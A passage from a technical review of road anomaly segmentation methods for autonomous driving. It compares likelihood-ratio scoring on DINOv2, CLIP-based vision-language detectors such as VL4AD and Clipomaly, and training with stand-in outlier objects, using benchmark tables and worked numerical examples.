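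Dropping the term may help. With two classes, logits of 8 and 2 produce the same softmax probabilities as logits of 2 and −4, although the first pair shows far more support for a known class. The largest logit preserves this difference, and max-logit beat softmax entropy by a wide margin on LostAndFound-NoKnown. For a softmax classifier, s is therefore a sensible score inspired by a likelihood ratio, but not an exact likelihood ratio.

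### The score for single pixels

The numbers below are invented.

| Pixel | p_out | q_in | log p_out − log q_in | Largest class logit | Score s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary road | 0.02 | 0.98 | −3.9 | 9 | −12.9 |
| crate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| convertible | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 8 | −7.2 |

A threshold of zero flags the crate but not the road. UEM wrongly flags the convertible, but the segmenter's confidence that it is a car outweighs UEM's score. The same calculation would miss an anomaly that resembles a known class, such as a caravan with the same scores as the convertible.

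During training, the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) turns the score into a probability, which is 0.77 for the crate, and the loss compares it with the true label. Because the class logits are fixed, only UEM can correct a mistake. If the segmenter classifies a pasted object as a car with a logit of 8, UEM must make p_out about 3,000 times as large as q_in just to raise the score to zero. Training therefore pushes UEM hardest on the objects that the segmenter misclassifies most confidently.

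### Two ways to model each part

The segmenter's head and UEM's head can each be generative or discriminative. A generative head models each class as a mixture of Gaussians in feature space and measures how well a pixel fits each class. A discriminative head is a single linear layer that only learns to tell the classes apart. The paper reports three of the four combinations because a generative UEM on a discriminative segmenter took too long to converge.

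| Segmenter head / UEM head | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| generative / generative | 94.1 | 88.3 | 93.8 | 71.3 |
| generative / discriminative | 92.5 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| discriminative / discriminative | 95.6 | 94.4 | 90.9 | 72.8 |

These are pixel AP values. The fully discriminative version is best on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, even though the likelihood-ratio argument fits it least well. Its FPR95 is 4.7 on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.1 on RoadObstacle21. No combination is best in every column, so taking the best value from each would overstate what any single model can do.

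High pixel AP did not mean good detection of whole objects. On RoadObstacle21, Shoeb and colleagues list a component F1 of only 43.3 for the discriminative version of UEM. PixOOD has a lower pixel AP but a component F1 of 50.8. UEM scores each location separately, and its output apparently breaks up into many small false regions.

### DINOv2, CLIP and Swin

To measure what the backbone adds, Nayal, Shoeb and Güney repeated the experiment with CLIP and with Swin, a transformer trained on labelled photographs. In this table, "known only" is the generative segmenter's density with no outlier training, and "full ratio" adds a discriminative UEM trained on COCO objects.

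| Backbone | mIoU on Cityscapes | RoadAnomaly: known only | RoadAnomaly: full ratio | Fishyscapes L&F: known only | Fishyscapes L&F: full ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin | 81.6 | 32.3 | 65.4 | 5.5 | 43.5 |
| CLIP | 77.8 | 50.7 | 87.8 | 13.3 | 55.8 |
| DINOv2 | 82.8 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 15.0 | 79.0 |

(One table in the paper gives 64.02 for DINOv2 with the full ratio on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. That is the gain over "known only", not the score.)

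CLIP is the worst of the three at segmenting known classes, yet it clearly beats Swin at finding unknown objects. Performance on known classes is evidently a poor guide to this task, and broad pretraining seems to matter more. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern without using stand-in outliers. With a density model fitted to frozen features, the pixel AP averaged over three validation sets was 27.6 for Swin, 74.3 for DINOv2 and 77.5 for its successor, DINOv3.

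Stand-in outliers still help when the pretrained backbone improves. Moving from Swin to DINOv2 reduces their benefit slightly on RoadAnomaly, from 33 points to 28, but increases it from 38 points to 64 on the small objects of Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Good features seem to make the outlier examples more useful there, perhaps because what UEM learns from a pasted suitcase carries over more easily to a real crate.

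A second experiment switched the backbone to DINOv2 in older methods that already used outliers. PEBAL, a 2022 method, trains a segmenter to give pasted objects low logits. Its pixel AP on RoadAnomaly was 45.1 originally and 93.0 with DINOv2, level with UEM. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where the objects are small, the same change lowered its AP from 58.8 to 51.1, while UEM reached 79.0. RbA, which flags pixels that don't fit any known class, gained 4 points on RoadAnomaly and lost 21 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. RbA was designed for Mask2Former, which may explain part of its loss. Large unknown objects thus become fairly easy to detect with DINOv2 and outliers under several training methods, but results on small ones still depend heavily on the method.

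### Allowing for poor stand-ins

UEM treats the COCO objects as a fair sample of the unknown. Marc Hölle and colleagues drop that assumption in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They also freeze DINOv2 and train a small network on pasted COCO objects, but they estimate the ratio directly. If known and pasted pixels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

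p_out(x) / p_in(x) = P(unknown | x) / P(known | x),

so any classifier that separates the two groups also estimates the ratio, and nobody has to model either distribution.

The weakness is that an ordinary classifier can be very confident about features unlike anything in its training data. Hölle and colleagues therefore have the network output an amount of evidence for each side, e_out and e_in, and use

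score = (e_out + 1) / (e_in + 1).

Suppose the evidence is 50 for unknown and 10 for known. The score is 51/11, or 4.6, close to the plain ratio of 5. With evidence of 0.5 and 0.1, the plain ratio is still 5, but the score drops to 1.4. Adding one to each amount of evidence pulls the score towards the neutral value of 1 when there is little evidence.

The network should have little evidence about a truly novel object and so give it a neutral score of about 1. Because average precision depends on rank, this is still useful: a road pixel with strong evidence for "known" scores close to zero. The risk of a miss is greater for novel objects that share parts with known ones. Hölle and colleagues report that their method misses tyres and parts of trailers because similar parts appear on vehicles in Cityscapes.

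They compared the evidential network with a standard classifier of the same design:

| Dataset | Standard: pixel AP / FPR95 | Evidential: pixel AP / FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 92.6 / 7.7 | 94.2 / 5.8 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 86.6 / 0.5 | 91.1 / 0.2 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 73.7 / 6.6 | 80.9 / 1.2 |
| RoadAnomaly | 91.3 / 5.9 | 93.0 / 4.8 |

The largest gain is on LostAndFound-NoKnown, whose boxes and pallets look least like the COCO objects. This suggests that a standard classifier performs worse when the stand-ins don't resemble the real obstacles, and that some of this drop in performance is avoidable.

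Hölle and colleagues also claim the lowest average FPR95 among the methods they compare, at 2.5 over five datasets. Their table lists an average of 3.5 for UNO, a Mask2Former method trained with outliers, but the four values in UNO's row average 2.4. The evidential method averages 2.8 on those four datasets.

The choice of DINOv2 layer also mattered. Hölle and colleagues tried six of the 24 layers and used layer 21, which worked best along with layer 16. Layers 1, 6 and 12 carried too little information about what an object is, and the last layer also did worse. The last layer may not be worse for other detectors. With a density model on DINOv3 and no outliers, Delić and colleagues got 77.5 from the final layer and 65.1 from one about two thirds of the way through.

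### OoDDINO

Despite its name, *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) builds on Grounding DINO rather than DINOv2. Grounding DINO is an open-vocabulary detector that draws boxes around objects named in a text prompt. The detector runs beside a frozen anomaly segmenter, either RbA or RPL, a 2023 method that also trains on outliers.

The detector receives the image and three maps from a segmentation model: the predicted classes, the softmax entropy and a second measure of confidence. Liu and colleagues train it to draw boxes around anomalies in synthetic images. Another small network then sets separate thresholds for pixels inside and outside the boxes. The same moderate anomaly score can therefore mark a pixel as unknown inside a box but normal elsewhere.

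| Base method | RoadAnomaly: alone / with OoDDINO | RoadAnomaly21: alone / with OoDDINO | RoadObstacle21: alone / with OoDDINO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RPL | 71.6 / 87.1 | 83.4 / 87.3 | 85.9 / 94.1 |
| RbA | 85.4 / 95.2 | 90.9 / 85.6 | 91.8 / 94.5 |

Pixel AP rises in five of the six cases and falls by 5 points for RbA on RoadAnomaly21. The effect on whole objects is larger. With RbA on RoadObstacle21, component F1 rises from 60.9 to 89.9, as expected from a method that groups pixels into boxes.

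Pretraining alone did not produce these gains. When Liu and colleagues used boxes from Grounding DINO without the uncertainty maps and marked everything outside them as normal, RPL's score fell from 71.6 to 63.3 on RoadAnomaly and from 96.9 to 77.1 on RoadObstacle21. The detector often missed the unknown object, which removed pixels that RPL had found by itself. Adding both new parts raised the two scores to 87.1 and 97.7. RPL's starting score of 96.9 on RoadObstacle21 differs from the 85.9 in the main comparison, so these figures are comparable only with each other.

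On RoadAnomaly, the trained detector's mean average precision was 0.90 for large objects but 0.50 for small ones. OoDDINO relies on outlier training in both the base method and its own detector, so it is not evidence that pretrained models can do without such training.

### Is an object still unknown after training on its kind?

The benchmarks allow a method to train on pasted-in animals and then be tested on a cow, and COCO contains cows, sheep and teddy bears. A network trained this way may in effect have learned a twentieth class called "unknown". Shoeb and colleagues ask whether such objects still count as out-of-distribution, and warn that a detector may overfit to the examples it has seen and miss new kinds of obstacle.

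The usual reply is that the network learns what thousands of varied pasted objects have in common, which is that each is a compact thing that doesn't fit the known classes. A network that learns this general notion of an object should also detect objects that were never pasted in.

Results on LostAndFound-NoKnown offer some support for this reply. COCO has no class for pallets or cardboard boxes, yet training on COCO objects raised the survey's DINOv2 model from 60.2 to 85.4 on this dataset. Recognizing particular COCO classes can hardly explain a gain that large. Hölle and colleagues' standard classifier scored lower on the same dataset, which suggests that the transfer is incomplete, although small objects would lower the score anyway.

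A network could also learn to detect the pasting itself, from hard edges or mismatched lighting. This can't be the whole explanation, because networks also succeed on real photographs. But it makes results on Fishyscapes Static weaker evidence, since the unknown objects in that test set are also pasted in. Shoeb and colleagues leave the dataset out of their survey for this reason.

A direct test would remove a whole group, such as animals, from the stand-ins and then measure how well the model detects animals. Shoeb and colleagues note that little research examines how the choice of outliers affects the results, and Nayal, Shoeb and Güney leave the question to future work. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) still lists dependence on diverse and relevant outliers as a weakness of training with stand-ins. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided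 Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) objects that the additional training makes such methods impractical. This objection applies less to UEM, which trains under 1% of the network's weights.

PixOOD is the natural counterexample. The survey ranks it first on LostAndFound-NoKnown, with 85.1 against 81.0 for UEM, but that is its road-and-sidewalk version. UEM has to accept all 19 known classes, so the fair comparison is with the version of PixOOD that does the same:

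| Method | Stand-in outliers | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PixOOD, all 19 classes | none | 86.0 | 82.6 | 64.2 |
| UEM | COCO | 95.6 | 94.4 | 81.0 |
| Evidential ratio | COCO | 94.2 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| SAFe (2026) | none | 95.9 | 95.5 | not reported |

When compared on equal terms, UEM outperforms PixOOD by 10 to 17 points, and the gap is widest on small objects. The methods also differ in other ways, so stand-in outliers may not account for the whole gap.

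SAFe uses no stand-in outliers and narrowly beats UEM on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks. In SAFe, Delić and colleagues fit density models to the features of two frozen DINOv3 backbones, one a transformer and one convolutional. SAM 3, a successor to Segment Anything that also accepts text prompts, then divides the image into segments, and SAFe averages the anomaly score over each one. SAFe also prompts SAM 3 with "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and lowers the score to the minimum wherever SAM 3 finds a match.

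Without SAM 3, SAFe scores 89.7 on RoadAnomaly but only 60.4 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where UEM scores up to 79.0. Adding SAM 3 raises SAFe's scores to 93.7 and 81.3. Frozen features alone therefore still fall well short of outlier training on small obstacles, but SAM 3's segments close the gap. SAFe avoids pasted COCO objects but relies on SAM 3's training for object boundaries.

The same treatment also helps methods that do use outliers. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, it raises UNO from 81.8 to 89.1, well above SAFe's 81.3, but on RoadAnomaly SAFe stays 5 points ahead. Results on ISSU, which tests on Indian streets, are also mixed. In the static part of the benchmark, the version of SAFe that Delić and colleagues built from Cityscapes images scored 93.8 for obstacles on the road, against RbA's 76.1, but only 32.1 over the whole image, against RbA's 56.4.

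## Can a model that matches images to words flag an object it has no word for?

A model like CLIP always picks the closest name on the list it is given, so with only the 19 Cityscapes classes, it mislabels a sheep just as an ordinary segmenter does. A user could describe unknown objects in words instead of pasting pictures of stand-in outliers into the training data. The descriptions might be unnecessary, though, since CLIP was presumably trained on many captioned images of sheep and caravans and may represent them differently from cars and roads.

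### A finite list of names

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested how well such models detect that the correct name is missing from their list. They ran six CLIP-type image classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes. Each model classified every photograph twice, first with all 1,000 class names on the list and then with the correct one removed. Every answer in the second run is wrong, so a useful confidence score should be lower in that run than for the correct answers in the first.

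CLIP named 31,023 photographs correctly when the full list was available. A confidence threshold low enough to keep 95% of those correct answers also accepted about 34,300 of the 50,000 wrong ones, so only 46.2% of all accepted answers were right. The best of the six models reached 58.4%. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of CLIP's accepted answers right rejected almost 97% of its correct ones.

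This test is harder than most cases in a road benchmark. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so removing one leaves many close substitutes on the list, whereas none of the 19 Cityscapes classes is close to a sheep. The ImageNet results are a better guide to objects that resemble a listed class, such as a caravan when the list includes "truck".

Adding more names to the list does not solve the problem, because each one is another chance for a wrong match. Miller and colleagues added names from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, choosing ones related to the ImageNet classes but not too closely. As the list grew, accuracy fell, and so did the ability to reject objects whose names were missing.

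They also tried nonsense words such as "braxl", on the theory that an object with no good match might be assigned to one of them. With 2,500 nonsense words, CLIP's wrong answers that named a real class fell from 50,000 to 35,092, but its accuracy with the full list fell from 62.1% to 57.3%. In some of the models, the nonsense words mostly caught errors that already had low confidence.

Driving scenes add a further difficulty. In *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation*, Zhao, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured it with CAT-Seg, an open-vocabulary segmenter built on CLIP. They trained one copy on 118,000 everyday photographs with 171 labelled classes, including 17 of the 19 driving classes in the test. It reached an mIoU of 31.6 on unfamiliar driving datasets, while a copy trained on about 3,000 Cityscapes images with only seven classes reached 49.3. Training on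 street scenes evidently helped more than training on more of the test classes. They also found that in unfamiliar conditions the similarity between image and text becomes noisy, so that "sky", for example, starts to match regions unrelated to the sky.

### How VL4AD scores a pixel

CLIP can still be useful with a finite list if the method looks at how well the best name fits instead of simply accepting it. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2024), in *VL4AD*, built a road anomaly detector this way. They started from FC-CLIP, an open-vocabulary segmenter that puts a Mask2Former decoder on top of a frozen CLIP image encoder. The encoder is a large convolutional network pretrained on two billion captioned images. VL4AD scores an image in four steps:

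1. The text encoder turns each known class name into a vector t, using phrases such as "a photo of a truck". This happens once, before the system runs.
2. The decoder produces 250 soft masks. Mask i has a value s_i between 0 and 1 at every pixel and comes with a vector v_i that describes what the mask covers.
3. The method computes the cosine similarity between v_i and every class vector, divides by a learned temperature T, and applies a softmax. The result is c_ik, the probability that mask i shows class k.
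4. The anomaly score of a pixel is

u = −max_k Σ_i s_i · c_ik.

This is Mask2Former's highest class score with the sign reversed, so weak support for even the best class means a high anomaly score.

Suppose one mask covers a road pixel with s = 0.98 and gives "road" a probability of 0.97. The score is −0.95. Another mask, with s = 0.90, covers a sheep, but its best class is "person" with a probability of only 0.40, so the score is −0.36. Any threshold between these two scores flags the sheep and not the road, even though "sheep" was not among the class names given to the model.

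If a road mask and a sidewalk mask each cover a pixel on the kerb with s = 0.5, and each gives its class a probability of 97%, then neither class scores more than about 0.49 at that pixel. The kerb therefore looks almost as anomalous as the sheep, even though the model assigns it almost entirely to two ordinary surfaces.

Zhong and colleagues fixed this by merging the 19 classes into three groups at test time: static background, moving objects and humans. Road and sidewalk then count as the same class, and the kerb's support rises to about 0.97. Using fewer groups helped up to a point, but FPR95 on RoadAnomaly got worse again with a single group. The single-group version also needs a different function, because a softmax over one group always gives a probability of one.

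The other addition is a set of synonyms for each class. "Vegetation" becomes vegetation, tree, trees, palm tree and bushes, and the method uses whichever matches best. This should help because CLIP learned from captions, and people rarely caption a photograph of a tree as "vegetation".

Some of these word choices depended on the test data. Zhong and colleagues noticed that "rider" matched animals in RoadAnomaly, so they replaced it with more specific terms such as "motorcyclist" and "wheelchair user". The change is sensible, but it means the RoadAnomaly score partly reflects adjustments made with that dataset in view. Words that help the model accept normal scenery can also lead it to accept obstacles. For example, the list for "terrain" includes "rock", and rocks are among the unknown objects in RoadAnomaly.

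### What vision-language pretraining contributed

To measure the effect of each part, Zhong and colleagues compared VL4AD with a version whose encoder had the same architecture but was pretrained on ImageNet-22K, a larger edition of ImageNet with labels instead of captions. They trained both versions the same way on COCO and Cityscapes. The table gives pixel AP and FPR95.

| Version (2024) | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
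| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-22K, encoder fine-tuned | 55.8 / 31.8 | 61.3 / 10.7 |
| ImageNet-22K, encoder frozen | 62.9 / 27.4 | 41.8 / 9.3 |
| vision-language, encoder frozen | 72.3 / 43.8 | 70.6 / 9.1 |
| the same, with merged classes | 75.9 / 15.3 | 74.5 / 4.2 |
| the same, with synonyms | 86.1 / 14.4 | 70.4 / 9.8 |
| the same, with both | 88.9 / 6.4 | 73.7 / 3.9 |

Among the frozen encoders, vision-language pretraining raised AP on RoadAnomaly by 9.4 points, and synonyms and merging added another 16.6, so most of the improvement on this dataset came from how the method used the names. On the small objects of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, however, changing the encoder added almost 29 points and the synonyms added nothing.

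FPR95 on RoadAnomaly at first worsened from 27.4 to 43.8. The new encoder ranked unknown pixels better overall but still scored some of them as more normal than much of the ordinary scenery. Merging classes cut FPR95 to 15.3, which suggests that much of the problem came from normal pixels whose support was split between two known classes.

The comparison can't show whether language or data caused the gain, because the vision-language encoder was trained not only with captions but also on more than a hundred times as many images, which were much more varied. Some evidence suggests that language isn't the main cause. In the backbone comparison by Nayal, Shoeb and Güney, DINOv2, which was trained without any text, beat CLIP at finding unknown objects both with and without stand-in outliers.

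Merging doesn't require language either, since an ordinary segmenter could add up its road and sidewalk probabilities in much the same way. Zhong and colleagues did not try this on the ImageNet version, and they point out that the published methods they compare with don't merge classes. Without merging, VL4AD scores 86.1 on RoadAnomaly, still above the 82.4 UNO scores when trained without outliers, but its FPR95 of 14.4 is worse than UNO's 9.2.

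VL4AD classifies each mask twice, once from features that the decoder has processed and once from the frozen CLIP encoder's output, and multiplies the two probabilities with adjustable weights. Using only the frozen output gave a pixel AP of 85.5 on RoadAnomaly but an FPR95 of 33.6. Using only the decoder's features gave 87.4 and 14.0. The chosen mixture, with 40% of the weight on the frozen output, reached 88.9 and 6.4. CLIP's knowledge is useful here mainly when combined with training on street scenes, which agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found for ordinary segmentation.

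Zhong and colleagues present VL4AD as needing no outlier data. That is true in the usual sense, but the decoder learned to segment COCO images, including animals, before it was trained on Cityscapes. It had therefore already learned to outline many of the kinds of animals in RoadAnomaly as separate objects. The ImageNet version had the same COCO training, so the ablation is still fair.

### The caravan

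On RoadAnomaly21, VL4AD reached a reasonable pixel AP of 82.5 but a very poor FPR95 of 82.4. Zhong and colleagues looked at the images and traced the high FPR95 to the model mistaking caravans for trucks with high confidence, an error that affected about 10% of the predictions. To catch 95% of the unknown pixels, the threshold had to be low enough to flag part of the caravans, and at that level it also flagged most of the normal scenery.

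The method can extend its list of names without retraining by adding words such as "caravan" to the softmax. It still takes the maximum only over the known classes, so any probability assigned to an added name leaves less for the known classes and raises the anomaly score.

The following cosine similarities are invented. The list has three known names and two added ones, and the temperature is 0.02.

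| Region | person | car | truck | caravan (added) | animal (added) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| truck | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| sheep | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| caravan | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| combine harvester | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

For the caravan, dividing the three known similarities by 0.02 gives 5, 10 and 12.5. The softmax probability of "truck" is then

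e^12.5 / (e^5 + e^10 + e^12.5) = 0.92.

The added name "caravan" has a value of 15, and "animal" has 4. With both in the denominator, the probability of "truck" becomes

e^12.5 / (e^5 + e^10 + e^12.5 + e^15 + e^4) = 0.08.

The same calculation for all four regions gives these values for the best-supported known class:

| Region | Known names only | With the added names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| truck | 0.99 | 0.94 |
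| sheep | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| caravan | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| combine harvester | 0.95 | 0.84 |

If the method flags regions that score below 0.7, it flags the sheep with or without the name "caravan", because no known name fits a sheep well. It flags the caravan only after someone has typed "caravan". The real truck loses a little support to the new name but stays safely above 0.7. The harvester also loses some support, but not enough to fall below 0.7, so the method still treats it as a truck.

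The added names cut FPR95 on RoadAnomaly21 from 82.4 to 3.3 and raised pixel AP from 82.5 to 92.9. Zhong and colleagues took the names from the test images' file names. Their list for this dataset contains eleven animal terms plus "carriage", "trailer", "caravan" and "tractor".

The improvement is good evidence that the frozen encoder could already distinguish a caravan from a truck, and that the model failed because its word list lacked "caravan". A fleet operator who learns of such a failure could correct it by adding one word, which takes much less work than collecting images and retraining.

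A score obtained by adding object names from the test set's file names is poor evidence that the method finds unexpected objects. Those names cover every kind of object in the test, and a car on the road has no such list. The score without added names, including its FPR95, is a closer estimate of how well the method detects unexpected objects.

Results with mismatched names support this reading. When Zhong and colleagues used the names from RoadAnomaly on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, pixel AP barely changed, from 73.7 to 73.8, and FPR95 rose slightly, from 3.9 to 4.6. They also tested names one at a time on RoadAnomaly and found that a name helps with objects of its own kind but makes no significant difference to others.

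Some useful names can be chosen without looking at the test set. The single word "animal" raised pixel AP on RoadAnomaly from 88.9 to 91.7, while the full list of names reached 92.2, and any engineer would think of animals. Cityscapes annotators had a label for caravans, so a list made from the dataset's discarded labels would have included "caravan". Zhong and colleagues suggest finding names by asking traffic safety experts and consulting accident statistics. They also tried the class names from the outlier images used to train RbA and got 91.8. Those names include "banana", "pizza" and "toilet", but also "cow", "zebra" and "bear", so the result is weak evidence that unrelated names help.

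A list fixed in advance would give a fairer measure. It would probably do well on animals and common vehicles, and badly on the stuffed toys and sleighs of RoadObstacle21, where VL4AD is already weak because the objects are small.

### Letting software choose the names

If people can't foresee every object, software might propose names after the camera has taken the picture. That also avoids an overlong list, since each image needs only a few extra words. Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, built such a system and named it Clipomaly. It uses CAT-Seg with a smaller CLIP encoder than VL4AD's, fine-tuned on Cityscapes, and works as follows:

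1. Compare the features at each location with the 19 known names and compute the softmax entropy, which is high when no name stands out.
2. Rescale the entropy of the image to run from 0 to 1, then separate known from unknown regions with a graph cut. This classic algorithm takes the least uncertain 10% of pixels as definitely known and the most uncertain 10% as definitely unknown. It then looks for the cheapest boundary between them, where cutting between similar neighbours is expensive.
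3. Collect candidate names. One option is the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), an image tagger that lists the things visible in a picture. A lighter option is to compare the whole image with every entry in a dictionary and keep the best matches.
4. Add each candidate to the 19 names in turn and see which pixels switch to it. Keep the candidate whose pixels overlap best with the unknown region from step 2.
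5. Segment the image again with the extended list. Every pixel that receives the new name counts as unknown.

If a donkey is on the road, the graph cut should outline an area where "person", "car" and the other known names all fit badly. The tagger might propose "donkey", "hay" and "road". The method discards "road" because it is already known, and keeps "donkey" if its pixels fill most of the outlined area. The car's planning software then gets a name along with the warning, which is useful because the car should respond differently to a donkey than to a plastic bag.

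The entropy map is an unreliable basis for this. As printed, the formula applies a softmax directly to cosine similarities, without first dividing them by a small temperature as VL4AD does. Suppose a pixel clearly matches "road", with a similarity of 0.3 against 0.1 for each of the other 18 names. Its entropy is 2.943, just below the maximum of 2.944 for 19 names. Step 2 stretches such tiny differences over the whole range. Because it rescales each image separately, some pixels always get the top value.

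Always treating the most uncertain 10% of pixels as unknown is also a problem when obstacles are small. The average obstacle in RoadObstacle21 covers 0.12% of the frame, so nearly all of those pixels must show something else. On an empty road, the dictionary version would still select a name and could raise a false alarm. Reichard and colleagues tested Clipomaly's anomaly detection on RoadAnomaly and RoadAnomaly21, which have large objects and no empty roads.

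The best version of Clipomaly largely avoids the weakness of the entropy map. With the RAM tagger, Reichard and colleagues got better results by ignoring the unknown region when choosing a name and keeping the candidate with the highest average similarity to its own pixels. In this version, an object counts as unknown because the tagger gave it a name that isn't among the 19. The method is still limited to a finite list, the tagger's vocabulary, but that list is far longer than 19 names.

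| Method | Names for unknown objects | RoadAnomaly: pixel AP / FPR95 | RoadAnomaly21: pixel AP / FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VL4AD (2024) | none | 88.9 / 6.4 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
| VL4AD (2024) | from the test file names | 92.2 / 5.8 | 92.9 / 3.3 |
| Clipomaly (2025) | RAM tagger | 84.7 / 14.9 | 92.2 / 8.8 |
| Clipomaly (2025) | WordNet dictionary | 76.5 / 27.4 | not reported |

Clipomaly finds names automatically, and on RoadAnomaly21 it nearly matches the pixel AP that VL4AD reached with names from the test set. This is the most encouraging result for automatic naming. On RoadAnomaly, however, Clipomaly does worse than VL4AD does with no added names. The two methods use different encoders and decoders, so we can't tell from the table which way of handling names is better.

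Clipomaly's dictionary is less of a handicap than it appears from the table. When Reichard and colleagues supplied the true outline of the unknown region and allowed several names per image, the dictionary version did slightly better than the tagger, with an overlap between predicted and true masks of 65.5% against 64.5%. Finding the right region is harder, and they name the accuracy of the uncertainty map as a limitation.

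The Clipomaly paper also argues that false alarms matter less with its method, because a wrongly flagged pixel still gets a meaningful name. If the system marks a puddle as unknown but labels it "puddle", the planner can decide to drive through it. This argument depends on the names being right. On RoadAnomaly, the similarity in meaning between generated and correct names was 0.69 with the tagger and 0.44 with WordNet, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the mismatches are harmless, such as "Indian elephant" for "elephant".

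Reichard and colleagues call Clipomaly the first CLIP-based method for anomaly and open-world segmentation in driving, but VL4AD, which their paper doesn't cite, had already used CLIP for road anomaly segmentation in 2024. The claim may still hold for a method that combines finding an unknown object, naming it and adding the name to the list. The omission also leaves readers without a comparison of the two approaches on the same encoder.

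Other researchers generate names before the system runs. *Leveraging Text-Driven Semantic Variation for Robust OOD Segmentation* (2025) describes a CLIP-based Mask2Former that draws names for unknown objects from WordNet according to their distance in meaning from the known classes. This is more principled than copying a test set's labels, but the list is still finite. Specific words seem worth the effort. In examples from *CoT-Segmenter* (2025), a model that reasons about the scene produced the prompts "sheep" and "tire", which gave cleaner masks than the generic prompt "object".

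### Using text only to recognise what is normal

Only the known classes can be listed completely, so two methods from 2026 use CLIP mainly to confirm that something is ordinary. They leave most of the search for unknown objects to a conventional segmenter.

VL-Anomaly, from *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, is designed to stop false alarms on odd-looking clouds and trees. It builds on Mask2Anomaly, a 2023 detector that adapts Mask2Former to this task. It adds a module trained to move each normal pixel's features towards CLIP's text vector for the correct class and away from the vectors for the other 18 classes. In the text prompts, 16 learned vectors precede each class name in place of a phrase like "a photo of a". VL-Anomaly also trains on stand-in outliers from COCO, so its results don't show whether text can replace them.

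The anomaly score combines three measures of support for each known class k:

score = 1 − max_k (0.7 · S_conf + 0.2 · S_text + 0.1 · S_img).

S_conf is the segmenter's own confidence, S_text is the similarity between the pixel's adjusted features and the text vector, and S_img is the similarity between the text vector and the image as a whole. S_img is the same for every pixel, so it can't locate anything and can only favour classes likely to appear in the scene. The paper describes the weights as "manually adjusted based on multiple datasets", which makes the results a little optimistic.

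| Dataset | Mask2Anomaly: pixel AP / FPR95 | VL-Anomaly (2026): pixel AP / FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoadAnomaly | 79.7 / 13.2 | 79.2 / 12.9 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 88.7 / 14.6 | 95.1 / 3.5 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 93.3 / 0.2 | 91.0 / 0.6 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 46.0 / 4.4 | 69.5 / 8.4 |

False alarms fell sharply only on RoadAnomaly21. Component F1 barely changed there (48.7 against 48.6), so fewer false alarms didn't lead to many more correctly outlined objects.

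On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, pixel AP rose by more than 23 points, but FPR95 nearly doubled. The ablation links the increase in FPR95 to the text alignment. A simple version with hand-written prompts raised AP from 46.0 to 60.1 but also raised FPR95 from 4.4 to 13.4, and later refinements reversed only part of that increase. VL4AD's change of encoder also raised both metrics on RoadAnomaly. A likely explanation is that text matching makes the model more confident about normal pixels, which removes many false alarms from the top of the anomaly ranking and raises AP. It also makes the model more confident about the few unknown objects that happen to fit a known name. Those objects get lower anomaly scores, which raises FPR95 because it depends on such hard cases.

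*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* uses CLIP as a final filter, without any training. The method takes the road mask from a Mask2Former trained on Cityscapes, draws a filled outline around it and looks for gaps in the mask. A gap may be an unknown object such as a crate or a known one such as a car, so the method crops each gap and uses CLIP to compare the crop with 19 phrases such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If any phrase gets a probability above 0.8, the method treats the object as known. Otherwise, it gives the region an anomaly score of 0.99.

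Cutting out the object suits CLIP, which was trained on pictures that mostly show one thing in the centre. The filter also limits the effect of CLIP's mistakes, because CLIP is applied only to the gaps and can't change the rest of the image. However, the method may not work with a retrained network, because it finds the road by taking the network's twentieth mask, and retraining could put the road in a different mask.

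The method builds on Maskomaly (2023), which detects anomalies from Mask2Former's masks without extra training. On the 100 validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the road-aware version raised pixel AP from 17.2 to 67.4 and cut FPR95 from 35.7 to 11.2. On RoadAnomaly, where many unknown objects stand beside the road or are too large to appear as gaps in it, AP rose only from 73.2 to 75.3. The paper reports no version that flags every gap without using CLIP, so how much of the gain comes from language is unknown. Neither dataset is a hard test for the filter, because with few known objects on the road, CLIP has few false alarms to remove.

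Another result comes closer to isolating CLIP's contribution. The method can add a few generic phrases, such as "something unusual in a driving scene", to the 19 class names. Without them, CLIP might give a crate a probability of 0.85 for "traffic sign" because the other 18 names fit even worse, and the filter would then discard a real obstacle. If a generic phrase matches the crate as well as "traffic sign" does, that probability drops to 0.85/1.85, or 0.46, and the crate stays flagged.

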